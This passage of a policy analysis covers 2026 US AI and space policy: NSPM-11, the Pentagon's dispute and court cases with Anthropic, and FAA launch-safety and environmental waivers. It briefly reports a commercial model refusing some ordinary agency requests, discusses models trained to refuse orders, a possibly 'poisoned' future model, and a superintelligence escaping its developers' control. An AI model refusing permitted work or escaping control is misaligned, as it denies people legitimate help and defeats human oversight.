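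NSPM-11 gives few clues about what the new directive will say on human judgement. Trump told Hegseth to make sure AI systems respect the chain of command and fit the four pillars, and to review the directive every year. He did not mention the standard of appropriate human judgement, although he criticised rival countries for using AI with little regard for human oversight. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warned that the update could radically change the American approach. Horowitz thought some revision made sense, since the technology had advanced and officials were already expecting one.

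A narrower dispute concerns definitions. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and that the Pentagon should update its definitions rather than start again. The wording matters because a weapon outside the definition does not need the two senior reviews.

The Pentagon has meanwhile gone ahead with organising its forces around these weapons. On 30 September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring together and improve drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress may write its own limits, and the Arms Control Association reported a first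 step in July (2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, is the fullest public account of what followed. The Pentagon's terms of use were looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, among other things, but they always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". At first, the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger. It granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

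In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept two. In January 2026, Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

Amodei defended the limit on weapons on safety grounds, arguing that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI enabled kinds of monitoring that existing law "was not written to address", so a lawful use could still violate people's rights. He accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

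Hegseth held that the president and his commanders decide how to fight, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, raised two concerns. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits, which could cost lives in a fast-moving operation. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Before the Pentagon took action, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

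On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since the first would treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and told all military contractors to end "any commercial activity" with the company, including work unrelated to the armed forces. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote "I think we are very close here".

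### Two designations and two rulings

A supply-chain risk designation lets the government exclude a supplier whose products could let someone spy on, sabotage or disable government systems. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and challenges under them go to different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
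| What that person might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | Sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Lin had temporarily blocked the government's actions in March. In her August ruling, she found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a hearing before acting. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a risk. Her ruling covered the designation, Trump's government-wide ban, and Hegseth's order to contractors.

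The government's evidence had changed during the case. Its reasons came from a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the designation. In March, Michael said that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation, but Anthropic produced unrebutted evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government then argued instead that a future version might be "poisoned", and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was a lack of trust. Lin doubted that the fear was genuine, partly because officials kept discussing the use of Anthropic's new Mythos model. News reports in April said that the NSA, part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

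Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues the Pentagon's case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He agrees that a national security claim should not end judicial review, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to tell contractors to stop all business with the company.

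Anthropic lost at each stage in the D.C. Circuit. In April, the judges refused to suspend the other designation while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a conflict. Their reasoning resembles the Supreme Court's in *Winter*.

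In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 Act does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes him as writing that it "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that Anthropic had no remote off switch, but noted that the company shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon will need new versions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that he also quoted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations.

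Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In the statute, "manipulate" comes after words such as "sabotage", so she read it as covering only deliberate subversion and deception, not an honest contract limit that the government dislikes.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute, so both rulings can be right on that point. They conflict on why the government acted. Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for speaking out, while the majority found that it acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. The 4 March email is consistent with the majority's account of a contract dispute, but it also makes it hard to believe that Michael considered the company a saboteur.

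The majority's reasoning could apply to any AI supplier, because every developer shapes new versions of its models through training. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors more uncertain about what counts as a risk. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

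On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but other agencies may use it and contractors may do unrelated business with Anthropic.

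### Who may change or switch off a fielded system

On 3 June, Hegseth refused to reconsider the designation. Two days later, Trump signed NSPM-11. Two of its clauses apply much of the Pentagon's position to every AI supplier.

The first clause requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Like the D.C. Circuit majority, Trump was concerned with what a supplier can do, whatever its intentions. The clause leaves unclear whether a company could disable a system if the government approved, though the White House fact sheet suggests that it could.

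The clause does not mention "all lawful uses", and it is unclear whether Anthropic's two limits would violate it. The limits exist only in a contract. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and that the Pentagon tests each new version of Claude before using it, so Claude might already comply with the clause. It is less clear that a model trained to refuse certain orders would comply, because the refusal itself could count as preventing use. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with the agency to fix the problem.

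There are good security reasons for this clause, since an army cannot plan around a system that a company's managers, or a hacker who has broken into the company, could turn off. But the clause also affects safety. If a developer discovers that a model already in use misidentifies ambulances as missile launchers in heavy rain, it can warn the Pentagon and offer a replacement, but it cannot withdraw the model. The fault will be fixed in time only if officials understand the warning and are willing to interrupt an operation. In describing the new policy, Nguyen assumes that the agencies will build this expertise, with their own test range, staff and computing power.

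The second clause directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. It also covers subcontractors. An agency can end a contract "for default", meaning the company broke it, or "for convenience", which requires no fault by the company. It can grant an exception of up to a year where national security requires one. Small Wars Journal lists the terminations among the 90-day tasks, but the clause has no deadline.

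Trump did not define a pattern of conduct or say who decides that one exists. The summary above Nguyen and Horowitz's commentary describes the clause as aimed at companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. The text is broader because the pillars also require reliable systems and forbid unlawful surveillance, so an agency could use the clause against a company that kept delivering faulty models or helped officials spy illegally. The dispute with Anthropic suggests that the Pentagon is more likely to use the clause against companies that set limits.

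The Pentagon has suppliers other than Anthropic. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks. Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat.

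## Space rules changed in the name of leadership

Since Trump set his goals for space, the FAA has been changing the rules that protect people on the ground, in aircraft and at launch sites. Most of these changes were still proposals as of 8 December 2026.

### From presidential goals to the FAA

Trump began in August 2025 with Executive Order 14335, which told the Secretary of Transportation to "reevaluate, amend, or rescind" Part 450 where the law allowed, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). He also told the department to eliminate or speed up environmental reviews for launch and reentry licences, as *DOT Issues Proposed Rule to Waive Environmental Regulations for Space Launches* (2026) reports. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires most of those reviews. Under this 1970 law, federal agencies must study the environmental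 effects of a major action before they take it, though an agency that finds serious effects can still go ahead.

The Trump administration is now loosening Part 450, a streamlined set of launch rules that Trump ordered in his first term. The FAA finished the rules in 2020. It began to enforce them fully only in March 2026, according to FLYING Magazine's *Environmentalists Condemn ‘Obscene’ FAA Space Licensing Proposal* (2026).

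Executive Order 14369 followed in December 2025 and set deadlines for its Moon and missile defence goals. The White House asked for more launches through "new and upgraded facilities, improved efficiency, and policy reforms" but named no safety rule to change. Trump also told his science adviser to propose revisions to the 2013 space transportation policy, which NSPM-17 replaced in August 2026. NSPM-17 calls for 1,000 launches and reentries a year by 2030, and the Moon missions and defence prototypes would account for only a small part of these. Most of the growth would have to come from other customers, chiefly satellite operators.

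The White House's NSPM-17 gives the Secretary of Transportation until mid-February 2027 to designate priority airspace for "critical space launch corridors". The Secretary of War has the same deadline to identify what prevents a launch within 48 hours of need. Trump told agencies to act within existing law and did not order anyone to lower a particular safety standard. That left the FAA to decide which protections to change.

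How far the country is from 1,000 depends on the count.

| Published figure for 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 181 | Launches from American soil, without reentries |
| 204 | Commercial launches and reentries that the FAA authorised in fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) |
| 217 | Commercial launches that the Transportation Department credits to the United States, out of 329 worldwide |

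The target covers both government and commercial flights and includes reentries, so none of these figures is directly comparable. The FAA's 204 comes closest, and by that count the country would need almost five times as many to meet the target.

The FAA forecasts 507 launches and reentries a year by 2036, according to a joint industry letter that CCIA (2026) published. The Transportation Department, the FAA's parent department, is aiming for 10,000 a year by 2035, about twenty times that forecast, according to Novelly (2026) in *US moves to cut more rocket launch regs*. The FAA justifies its largest proposal with its own forecast, in which operations more than double in a decade, while officials presented the December proposals as steps towards 10,000.

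### What is in force and what is proposed

| Date in 2026 | Change | Whom it affects | Status on 8 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Withdrawal of a rule on old rocket stages | Satellite operators, people under falling stages | Withdrawn; the rule never took effect |
| 8 June | End of a cap on flights near falling debris | Airline passengers and crews | In force |
| 30 July | Waiver of 13 laws | People and wildlife near launch sites | Proposed; comments closed 31 August |
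| 6 October | Five changes to Part 450 | Mainly applicants | Proposed |
| 9 November | Three changes to Part 450 | People under flight and reentry paths | Proposed; comments due 9 December |
| 9 November | Correction of six errors | Nobody, according to the FAA | Final and in force |
| 7 December | Two changes to Part 450 | Launch staff and people near launch pads | Proposed; 30 days for comments |

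The FAA has put its rule changes through ordinary public comment and has not relied on the exception for military functions. The cap on flights was an internal policy, so officials could end it with a memo.

In *FAA Examining 11 Rules to Streamline Commercial Space Activity*, Daleo (2026) counts 11 pending changes to Part 450. Ten were proposed in October, November and December, and the eleventh is probably the July waiver, which also amends Part 450.

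### The proposal to waive 13 laws

On 30 July the FAA proposed to stop applying 13 federal laws when it licenses launches, reentries and the sites for them, or permits experimental flights. The California Attorney General's *Comments on Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) list all 13:

- Air and noise: the Clean Air Act and the Noise Control Act
- Water and coasts: the Clean Water Act, Coastal Zone Management Act, Rivers and Harbors Act, Wild and Scenic Rivers Act and National Marine Sanctuaries Act
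- Wildlife and fisheries: the Endangered Species Act, Marine Mammal Protection Act and Magnuson-Stevens Fishery Conservation and Management Act
- Reviews and heritage: NEPA, the National Historic Preservation Act and a section of the Department of Transportation Act that protects parks and historic sites

The waiver would be automatic. Morgan Lewis' *FAA and FCC Actions Signal Narrower Reviews for Commercial Space Activities* (2026) points out that the listed requirements "shall not apply", so the FAA would not decide case by case. The proposal also mentions airspace closures, airport layout approvals and federal land leases.

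The FAA cites 51 U.S.C. 50905(b)(2)(C), part of a law that Congress first passed in 1984. The provision allows the Secretary of Transportation to drop a requirement of federal law from a licence or permit. The Secretary must do so by regulation, after consulting the head of the agency responsible for the law, and must decide that the requirement "is not necessary to protect" public health and safety, the safety of property, and the country's national security and foreign policy interests.

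For a Clean Air Act exemption, the president must find that it serves national security. To waive a requirement here, the Secretary must find that it is not needed to protect national security, public health or property. A claim that environmental reviews help China by delaying American rockets might support the finding on security, but it would not show that people near a launch site do not need the Clean Air Act. The security claim is therefore mainly the political reason for the waiver.

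The list of interests does not include wildlife or scenery. A 2024 study, cited by the Center for Biological Diversity and mentioned in FLYING Magazine, found egg damage or loss in every monitored shorebird nest near SpaceX's Texas site after one launch. The FAA could accept that finding and still argue that the Endangered Species Act does nothing for human health or safety. That argument is much harder to make about the Clean Air Act, because its stated aims include promoting "the public health and welfare".

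### The FAA's reasoning

The FAA argues that applicants go through overlapping reviews by several agencies, which delay launches without making anyone safer. Many rockets launch from sites that the Air Force or NASA owns, and those agencies must do their own NEPA reviews. The FAA says a waiver at such sites would "merely shift the responsibility" for the review to another agency.

The FAA also relies on the Supreme Court's 2025 decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which told judges to defer more to agencies in NEPA cases. Adams and Reese's *All Systems Go* reports that the FAA borrowed the Court's phrase "course correction" for its own plan. But the decision was about how judges review an agency's environmental study, and an agency that has waived NEPA would not produce one.

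The FAA's finding on necessity is tentative. It concluded that the 12 laws other than NEPA "may not be necessary in some or all licensing circumstances", but the statute requires it to decide that a requirement is not necessary. It also asked the public for quantified evidence on whether the 13 laws had ever reduced environmental harm from launch sites. That request is sensible, but it suggests that the FAA had not settled the point when it proposed the waiver. The FAA planned to consult other agencies after the proposal, according to FLYING Magazine. That would satisfy the statute if it happened before the final rule.

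### Objections and the industry's reply

California's main objection is about the statute's wording, "a requirement of a law" for "a license or permit", which the state reads as one specific requirement for one specific licence. The argument about licences looks weak. The Secretary has a separate power to waive rules for a single applicant, and the FAA's existing procedures distinguish such waivers from repealing a requirement by regulation, which would normally cover everyone. The argument about requirements is stronger, because the FAA proposes to set aside entire statutes without going through the requirements in each one.

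California also argues that nobody can know whether these laws will be unnecessary for every future rocket, at any site and any launch rate. It disputes the claim that other agencies would take over the reviews, because at a private site there may be no other federal agency to do so. If the state is right, the waiver would have the most effect at private sites, such as SpaceX's Starship base in Texas, and the least at the big federal ranges.

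The environmental law group Earthjustice filed objections for DarkSky International, Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and American Bird Conservancy (2026). Earthjustice quotes Representative Harold Volkmer, who helped write the 1984 bill and told the House that the Secretary could waive requirements "on an individual basis with respect to any launch". Volkmer may have meant the separate power over single applicants, so the quotation is weak support for the objections.

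A better argument comes from comparing the launch law with the law behind the wall on the Mexican border. Courts have upheld sweeping environmental waivers for the wall, but in that law Congress let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive "all legal requirements" in his "sole discretion". The launch law contains neither phrase and requires findings on health and safety. The three groups also cite the Supreme Court's rule that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a question of great national importance.

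As evidence of harm, they describe exhaust and reentry particles that deplete the ozone layer, toxic propellants such as hydrazine, explosions, and rocket bodies that fall out of orbit. The first two are directly relevant to the waiver, which would remove reviews that deal with pollution. Explosions and falling debris are less relevant because they come mainly under Part 450, which would still apply.

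Coverage of the waiver included older criticism from pilots. In October 2025 Steve Jangelis, safety chair of the Air Line Pilots Association, warned of a "high potential for debris striking an aircraft" and accused the FAA of ignoring basic airspace problems. He was criticizing how the FAA manages launches, which the waiver would affect mostly through airspace closures.

The industry's strongest evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. The Commercial Space Federation (2026), a trade association, cites the office's finding that all 22 of the FAA's commercial space reviews up to 2023 identified no significant environmental effect, or none after the operator took measures to reduce it. Nineteen of the reviews built on earlier studies. The federation concludes that officials now understand the effects well and that repeating the reviews wastes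 time.

Some of the recorded effects may have been small only because the reviews led to precautions. When the Air Force approved more Falcon launches from Vandenberg in California in 2025, it attached 17 pages of measures to protect air, water and wildlife. Reviews of a few launches a year also give little indication of the effects of a thousand a year. California concedes that none of the 13 laws has halted or obstructed a spaceport there, which suggests that the state's launch industry has grown under them.

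The federation adds that the waiver would not exempt companies from the Clean Air Act or Clean Water Act. A launch company might still need a pollution permit, but the FAA would no longer check for compliance before issuing a licence. The federation wants the FAA to apply the waiver as broadly as possible and to look regularly for more laws to add. The FAA has already suggested the Ocean Dumping Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act.

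Some supporters of lighter rules also dislike the proposal. In *Comments to Federal Aviation Administration Regarding Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Actions*, Scherer (2026) wants to end harmful NEPA reviews but faults a uniform waiver for giving up the "risk-based, evidentiary approach" that justifies deregulation. Secure World Foundation's *Comments on FAA Proposal to Waive Statutory Requirements* (2026) support a modern licensing process that keeps the ability to understand and manage environmental effects. The public had sent 10,153 comments by 7 August, according to the FAA's (2026) official record of the proposal.

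### The Part 450 proposals, one at a time

The October proposals mostly concern paperwork. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Five Actions* lists four main changes:

- Companies could apply electronically, which changes nobody's protection.
- They could combine three safety analyses in one submission. People on the ground would lose nothing as long as the content stayed the same.
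- They could skip an analysis if another approved method already covered the requirement. The public would then depend on the FAA being right that the two overlap.
- They would have more flexibility to show an "equivalent level of safety". This matters most for people on the ground, because it lets a company replace a written requirement with its own method if the FAA accepts that the result is as safe.

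The November proposals concern what the FAA calls high consequence events, such as an accident with several casualties. Part 450 limits the average risk of each launch, but the FAA also wants to protect against rare accidents that hurt many people at once.

One proposal covers random reentries, such as when a company leaves a spent rocket stage in low orbit and air resistance brings it down weeks later at a place nobody chose. The company can currently show that it has guarded against a high consequence event in one of three ways. It can use flight abort, which means destroying or stopping a vehicle that goes wrong, it can prove that the vehicle is reliable enough, or it can show by calculation that the average number of casualties from a failure would be below a threshold. Only the calculation is practical for random reentries.

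The FAA would accept a fourth method, in which the company shows that the stage would break into pieces too small or scattered to cause several casualties in one event. The change affects people under the falling stage's path, which can cross much of the world. According to the FAA, the fragments spread over vast and mostly empty areas, so separate pieces are unlikely to hurt several people. This argument is reasonable for people on the ground, but a single fragment that hit an airliner could kill everyone on board.

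Another proposal would let a company turn off its abort system for part of a flight. At present, a company can turn it off only when an abort would no longer materially reduce the risk for the rest of the flight and no key safety events remain. The FAA would instead apply this test to each phase separately. A rocket could then fly over open ocean with the system off, but people under the later part of the route would rely on it coming back on before the rocket reached land.

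The last of the November proposals would change how companies calculate expected casualties when a rocket goes off course. Part 450 requires a company to set limits on the rocket's path so that the expected number of casualties from such a failure is at most 0.01, or one for every hundred failures. Some applicants calculated this separately for flights that the abort system ends and flights that stray without an abort, while others made only one of the two calculations. The FAA wants a single figure for each kind of failure that averages both outcomes.

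An invented example shows why this could matter. Suppose the abort works in nine out of ten failures, with expected casualties of 0.002, and the rocket strays in the tenth, with expected casualties of 0.05. The weighted average is 0.0068, which passes, although the figure for the straying rocket is five times the limit. The proposal would protect people near the flight path less than two separate tests would, but more than a single test that left out the straying rocket.

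The FAA expects small savings from these changes. It estimates that the random reentry option would save each applicant $5,777 and the agency $3,897 per application. It expects about 40 new applications in five years, so the combined savings would be about $387,000 if every applicant used the option. The average would save the industry $53,880 over the same period. These savings are tiny for changes justified by claims about national leadership, though a shorter review might be worth more to a company than the engineers' time it saves.

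The clearest loss of protection is in the December proposals. Part 450 currently requires companies to assess the harm that rocket debris could do to people, including the launch company's own staff. The FAA would exclude staff, so that the assessment "covers only the general public". Staff know the risks and are trained for them, but excluding them could allow a company to pass the assessment with more danger to its workers than before.

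The other December proposal concerns ground safety, such as the handling of fuel and explosives before a launch. A company at a commercial site on government land would no longer have to meet the FAA's own ground requirements if it used federal safety services that the FAA had already approved. This could remove real duplication, provided that someone keeps checking those services, because workers and neighbours would rely on them.

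Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the changes would speed up launches "without compromising on safety", Novelly reports. *Trump Administration Moves to Ease Rocket Launch Safety Laws* (Kluger, 2026) places them in a series of policy shifts towards the 10,000 figure. The U.S. Department of Transportation plans a larger overhaul of the rules in 2027. It is also hiring more staff for the FAA's space office, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space*. More reviewers could shorten the wait for a licence without removing any protection.

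### The withdrawn rule on old rocket stages

Rockets leave their upper stages in orbit unless someone plans to remove them. A stage can hit a satellite and create more debris, or eventually fall to Earth out of control. The FAA's *Mitigation Methods for Launch Vehicle Upper Stages* (2023) proposed that companies remove upper stages within 25 years, by bringing them down through the atmosphere or moving them to a disposal orbit.

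The FAA withdrew that proposal in January 2026. FOD News' *FAA Kills Proposed Rule Requiring Rocket Upper Stages to Deorbit* quotes the agency as saying that the idea "requires further study" and that it wanted to consider the 40 comments it had received, though it had already had more than two years to do so. The rule had never taken effect, so no existing protection was lost, but the FAA dropped the proposed limit just as it was preparing for many more launches.

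The withdrawal fits poorly with the space order Trump issued a month earlier, in which he asked for "effective and responsible approaches" to orbital debris and wanted the United States to set the standards. Debris also threatens military satellites, so a removal rule would have served security as well as safety. Earthjustice's clients say more than 2,300 rocket bodies are already in orbit and will come down uncontrolled.

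### Starship debris and air traffic

SpaceX's Starship, the largest rocket ever built, has caused most of the recent concern about falling debris. Its first test flight in 2023 threw chunks of concrete up to six miles and started a 3.5-acre fire on protected land in Texas. Environmental groups sued the FAA for not requiring a fuller review, and a federal judge dismissed the case in 2025.

The danger to aircraft became clear in January 2025, when the seventh Starship exploded and scattered debris over the Caribbean. The eighth broke up that March, and the FAA said at the time that the breakup had disrupted about 240 flights, 28 of which diverted. Internal FAA documents called one of the 2025 explosions a "potential extreme safety risk" to aircraft, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The Air Current cites.

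SpaceX denies this. "No aircraft have been put at risk", it wrote in December 2025, arguing that all the debris fell inside areas agreed in advance. Astronomy's *FAA warns ‘catastrophic’ spaceflight mishaps pose threat to aircraft* notes that neither SpaceX nor the FAA had published where the debris landed. Even if SpaceX is right about the location, aircraft could still have been at risk. AVweb's *FAA Warns of Growing Space Launch Risks to Aircraft* explains that the FAA closes a hazard area before a launch but activates the larger debris response area only after something goes wrong. Aircraft may already be inside that larger area when the debris starts to fall.

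In January 2026 the FAA issued a safety alert warning pilots of the risk of "catastrophic failures", and five months later it relaxed its own limit on that risk. Air traffic controllers normally accept at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophe per flight from a single hazard, according to the FAA's *Order JO 1000.45* (2024). As an exception, the FAA let up to 6,412 aircraft in any 12 months fly at higher risk in the outer parts of launch hazard areas. It removed that cap on 8 June 2026 (Head, 2026, *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris*). The most dangerous inner parts remain closed.

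The FAA had chosen the cap to give 95% confidence that launch and reentry debris would cause no fatal air accident in 80 years. At 6,412 flights a year, that period covers 512,960 flights, so a 95% chance of no accident means a risk of about one in ten million per flight, a hundred times the normal limit. If the FAA let ten times as many aircraft through at the same risk, the chance of 80 years without an accident would fall to about 60%. The real risk per flight may be lower, and traffic through these areas may not grow tenfold, but without a cap no policy prevents that growth.

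The FAA can reduce the risk to airline passengers by closing more airspace for each launch, but airlines then have to delay or reroute more flights. This trade-off becomes harder as the number of launches grows. The FAA has allowed SpaceX 25 Starship launches a year from Texas, five times the earlier limit, and has approved routes over more of the American mainland that could disrupt thousands of airline flights a year. SpaceX's fourteenth Starship reached orbit on 28 September 2026, the first to do so, and Musk wants as many as 10,000 launches a year by 2030.

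### Data centres in orbit

Plans for data centres in orbit link the arguments for leading in AI and in space. The data centres would be satellites that carry AI chips, run on solar power instead of the electricity grid, and send their results to the ground. If American AI came to depend on them, launch delays would also slow AI, and supporters of looser launch rules could cite competition in either AI or space.

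In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate up to a million satellites as an orbital data centre. Even if each rocket carried a hundred of them, putting up a million would take 10,000 launches, as many as the Transportation Department wants in all of 2035. More launches would be needed to replace satellites as they wore out.

No agency specifically licenses computing in space. The FCC licenses radio frequencies and interprets that role narrowly, as its decision on a different kind of satellite shows. Shortly before the FAA proposed its waiver, the FCC gave Reflect Orbital a two-year authorisation for Earendil-1, a test satellite that would reflect sunlight towards Earth. Opponents warned of possible effects on astronomy, wildlife, aviation and the environment. The FCC considered radio frequencies and orbital debris but declined to weigh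 objections to the reflector itself, because it did not think a communications licence gave it authority over them.

The FCC also stressed that it was approving one test satellite, not a fleet, so the decision does not settle what it should do about a million satellites. But its reasoning would apply to much of the case against orbital data centres. Objectors could raise interference or collisions, while the FCC might again treat complaints about the night sky or pollution of the upper atmosphere as outside its remit.

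The FAA takes a broad view of its power to waive laws and the FCC takes a narrow view of its power to license satellites, but the results are similar. Morgan Lewis notes that companies and their opponents may then have to ask which regulator, if any, is responsible for the remaining effects. An orbital data centre could launch from a private site without any federal agency having been required to examine its environmental effects.

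To cover part of this gap, Trump told the Commerce Department in Executive Order 14335 to develop a process for approving new kinds of space activity that existing rules do not clearly cover. The department has since proposed one, but it would be voluntary, like the federal testing scheme for frontier AI models.

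## Is there a race that one country can win?

When the heads of several AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, Trump replied "Whoever wins AI, wins". He also told reporters that the United States was leading China and that "frankly I want to keep it that way", according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. His slogan is the short form of an argument with four premises:

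1. There is a race, and its winner gains a large and lasting advantage.
2. The rival is close behind and will not hold back.
3. Oversight costs the leader some of its lead.
4. Falling behind is worse than the accidents that oversight would prevent.

If all four are true, speed should come before oversight. Officials usually state only one or two of them at a time. Lawfare, a legal publication that disputes the argument, quotes Vance's fear that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", which assumes that China would not pause too. It also quotes Hegseth's view that in military AI "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The case for looser launch rules has the same structure, but the competition is for lunar sites and orbits.

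How much a delay matters depends largely on whether the advantage is "lasting", as the first premise has it. If a rival matches each American model seven months later, the United States loses one month of its lead by delaying one month. If the first country to reach some level of AI stays ahead for good, the same delay could determine which country that is.

The first two premises also conflict to some extent. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that breakaway dominance is unlikely because Chinese laboratories keep following American ones within months, at a fraction of the cost. Anyone who believes both that China is close and that the winner will stay ahead has to explain why China would stop catching up.

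### What the winner of an AI race would gain

The usual explanation is that AI will speed up AI research. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) makes this case in detail. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms. It then uses the resulting models to do more of the research on the next ones. American companies have far more chips, so their lead should grow with each round. The paper cites an estimate that China's Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it restricts China's access to chips and to the outputs of American models.

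Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected more than a two-year lead. In a 2024 essay, he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give "a decisive economic and military advantage" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

Anthropic's military argument is that a government could put a new AI ability to use quickly. If a model learned to coordinate a swarm of drones, the government that controlled it could field that ability "in weeks, not years", according to the paper. The paper's best example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can hack. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, China's government could have used it against American networks before anyone had repaired them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and had early access to Mythos, fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025.

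The country that leads in AI might also set standards. Anthropic expects the political system that produces the most advanced AI to shape the rules for its use, and fears that a Chinese lead would spread automated surveillance and repression. David Sacks has defined winning in more commercial terms, as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", according to Transformer.

Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories, so it has an interest in this argument. But its claims are more modest than Trump's slogan. It says "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and it expects a continuing contest for advantage. It also says a large lead would make safety work easier. It therefore accepts much of the first two premises, but it does not conclude that speed should come before oversight.

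In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that a country could turn a lead in AI into lasting control. They point out that Aschenbrenner's plan requires the United States to reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and then either intimidate a nuclear-armed China or disarm it with acceptable losses. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks China could use countermeasures that would make it hard even for a superintelligence to find submarines or stop every missile. Other analysts expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

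They also raise the possibility that nobody wins. If the first superintelligence escaped its developers' control, the country that built it would not have the advantage described in the first premise.

### Invention and diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country gains more from spreading a technology through its economy than from inventing it. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he applies this to general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computing, which are useful across many industries. Japan led in several electronics industries in the 1980s, for example, but did not overtake the United States, which spread computing more widely through its economy.

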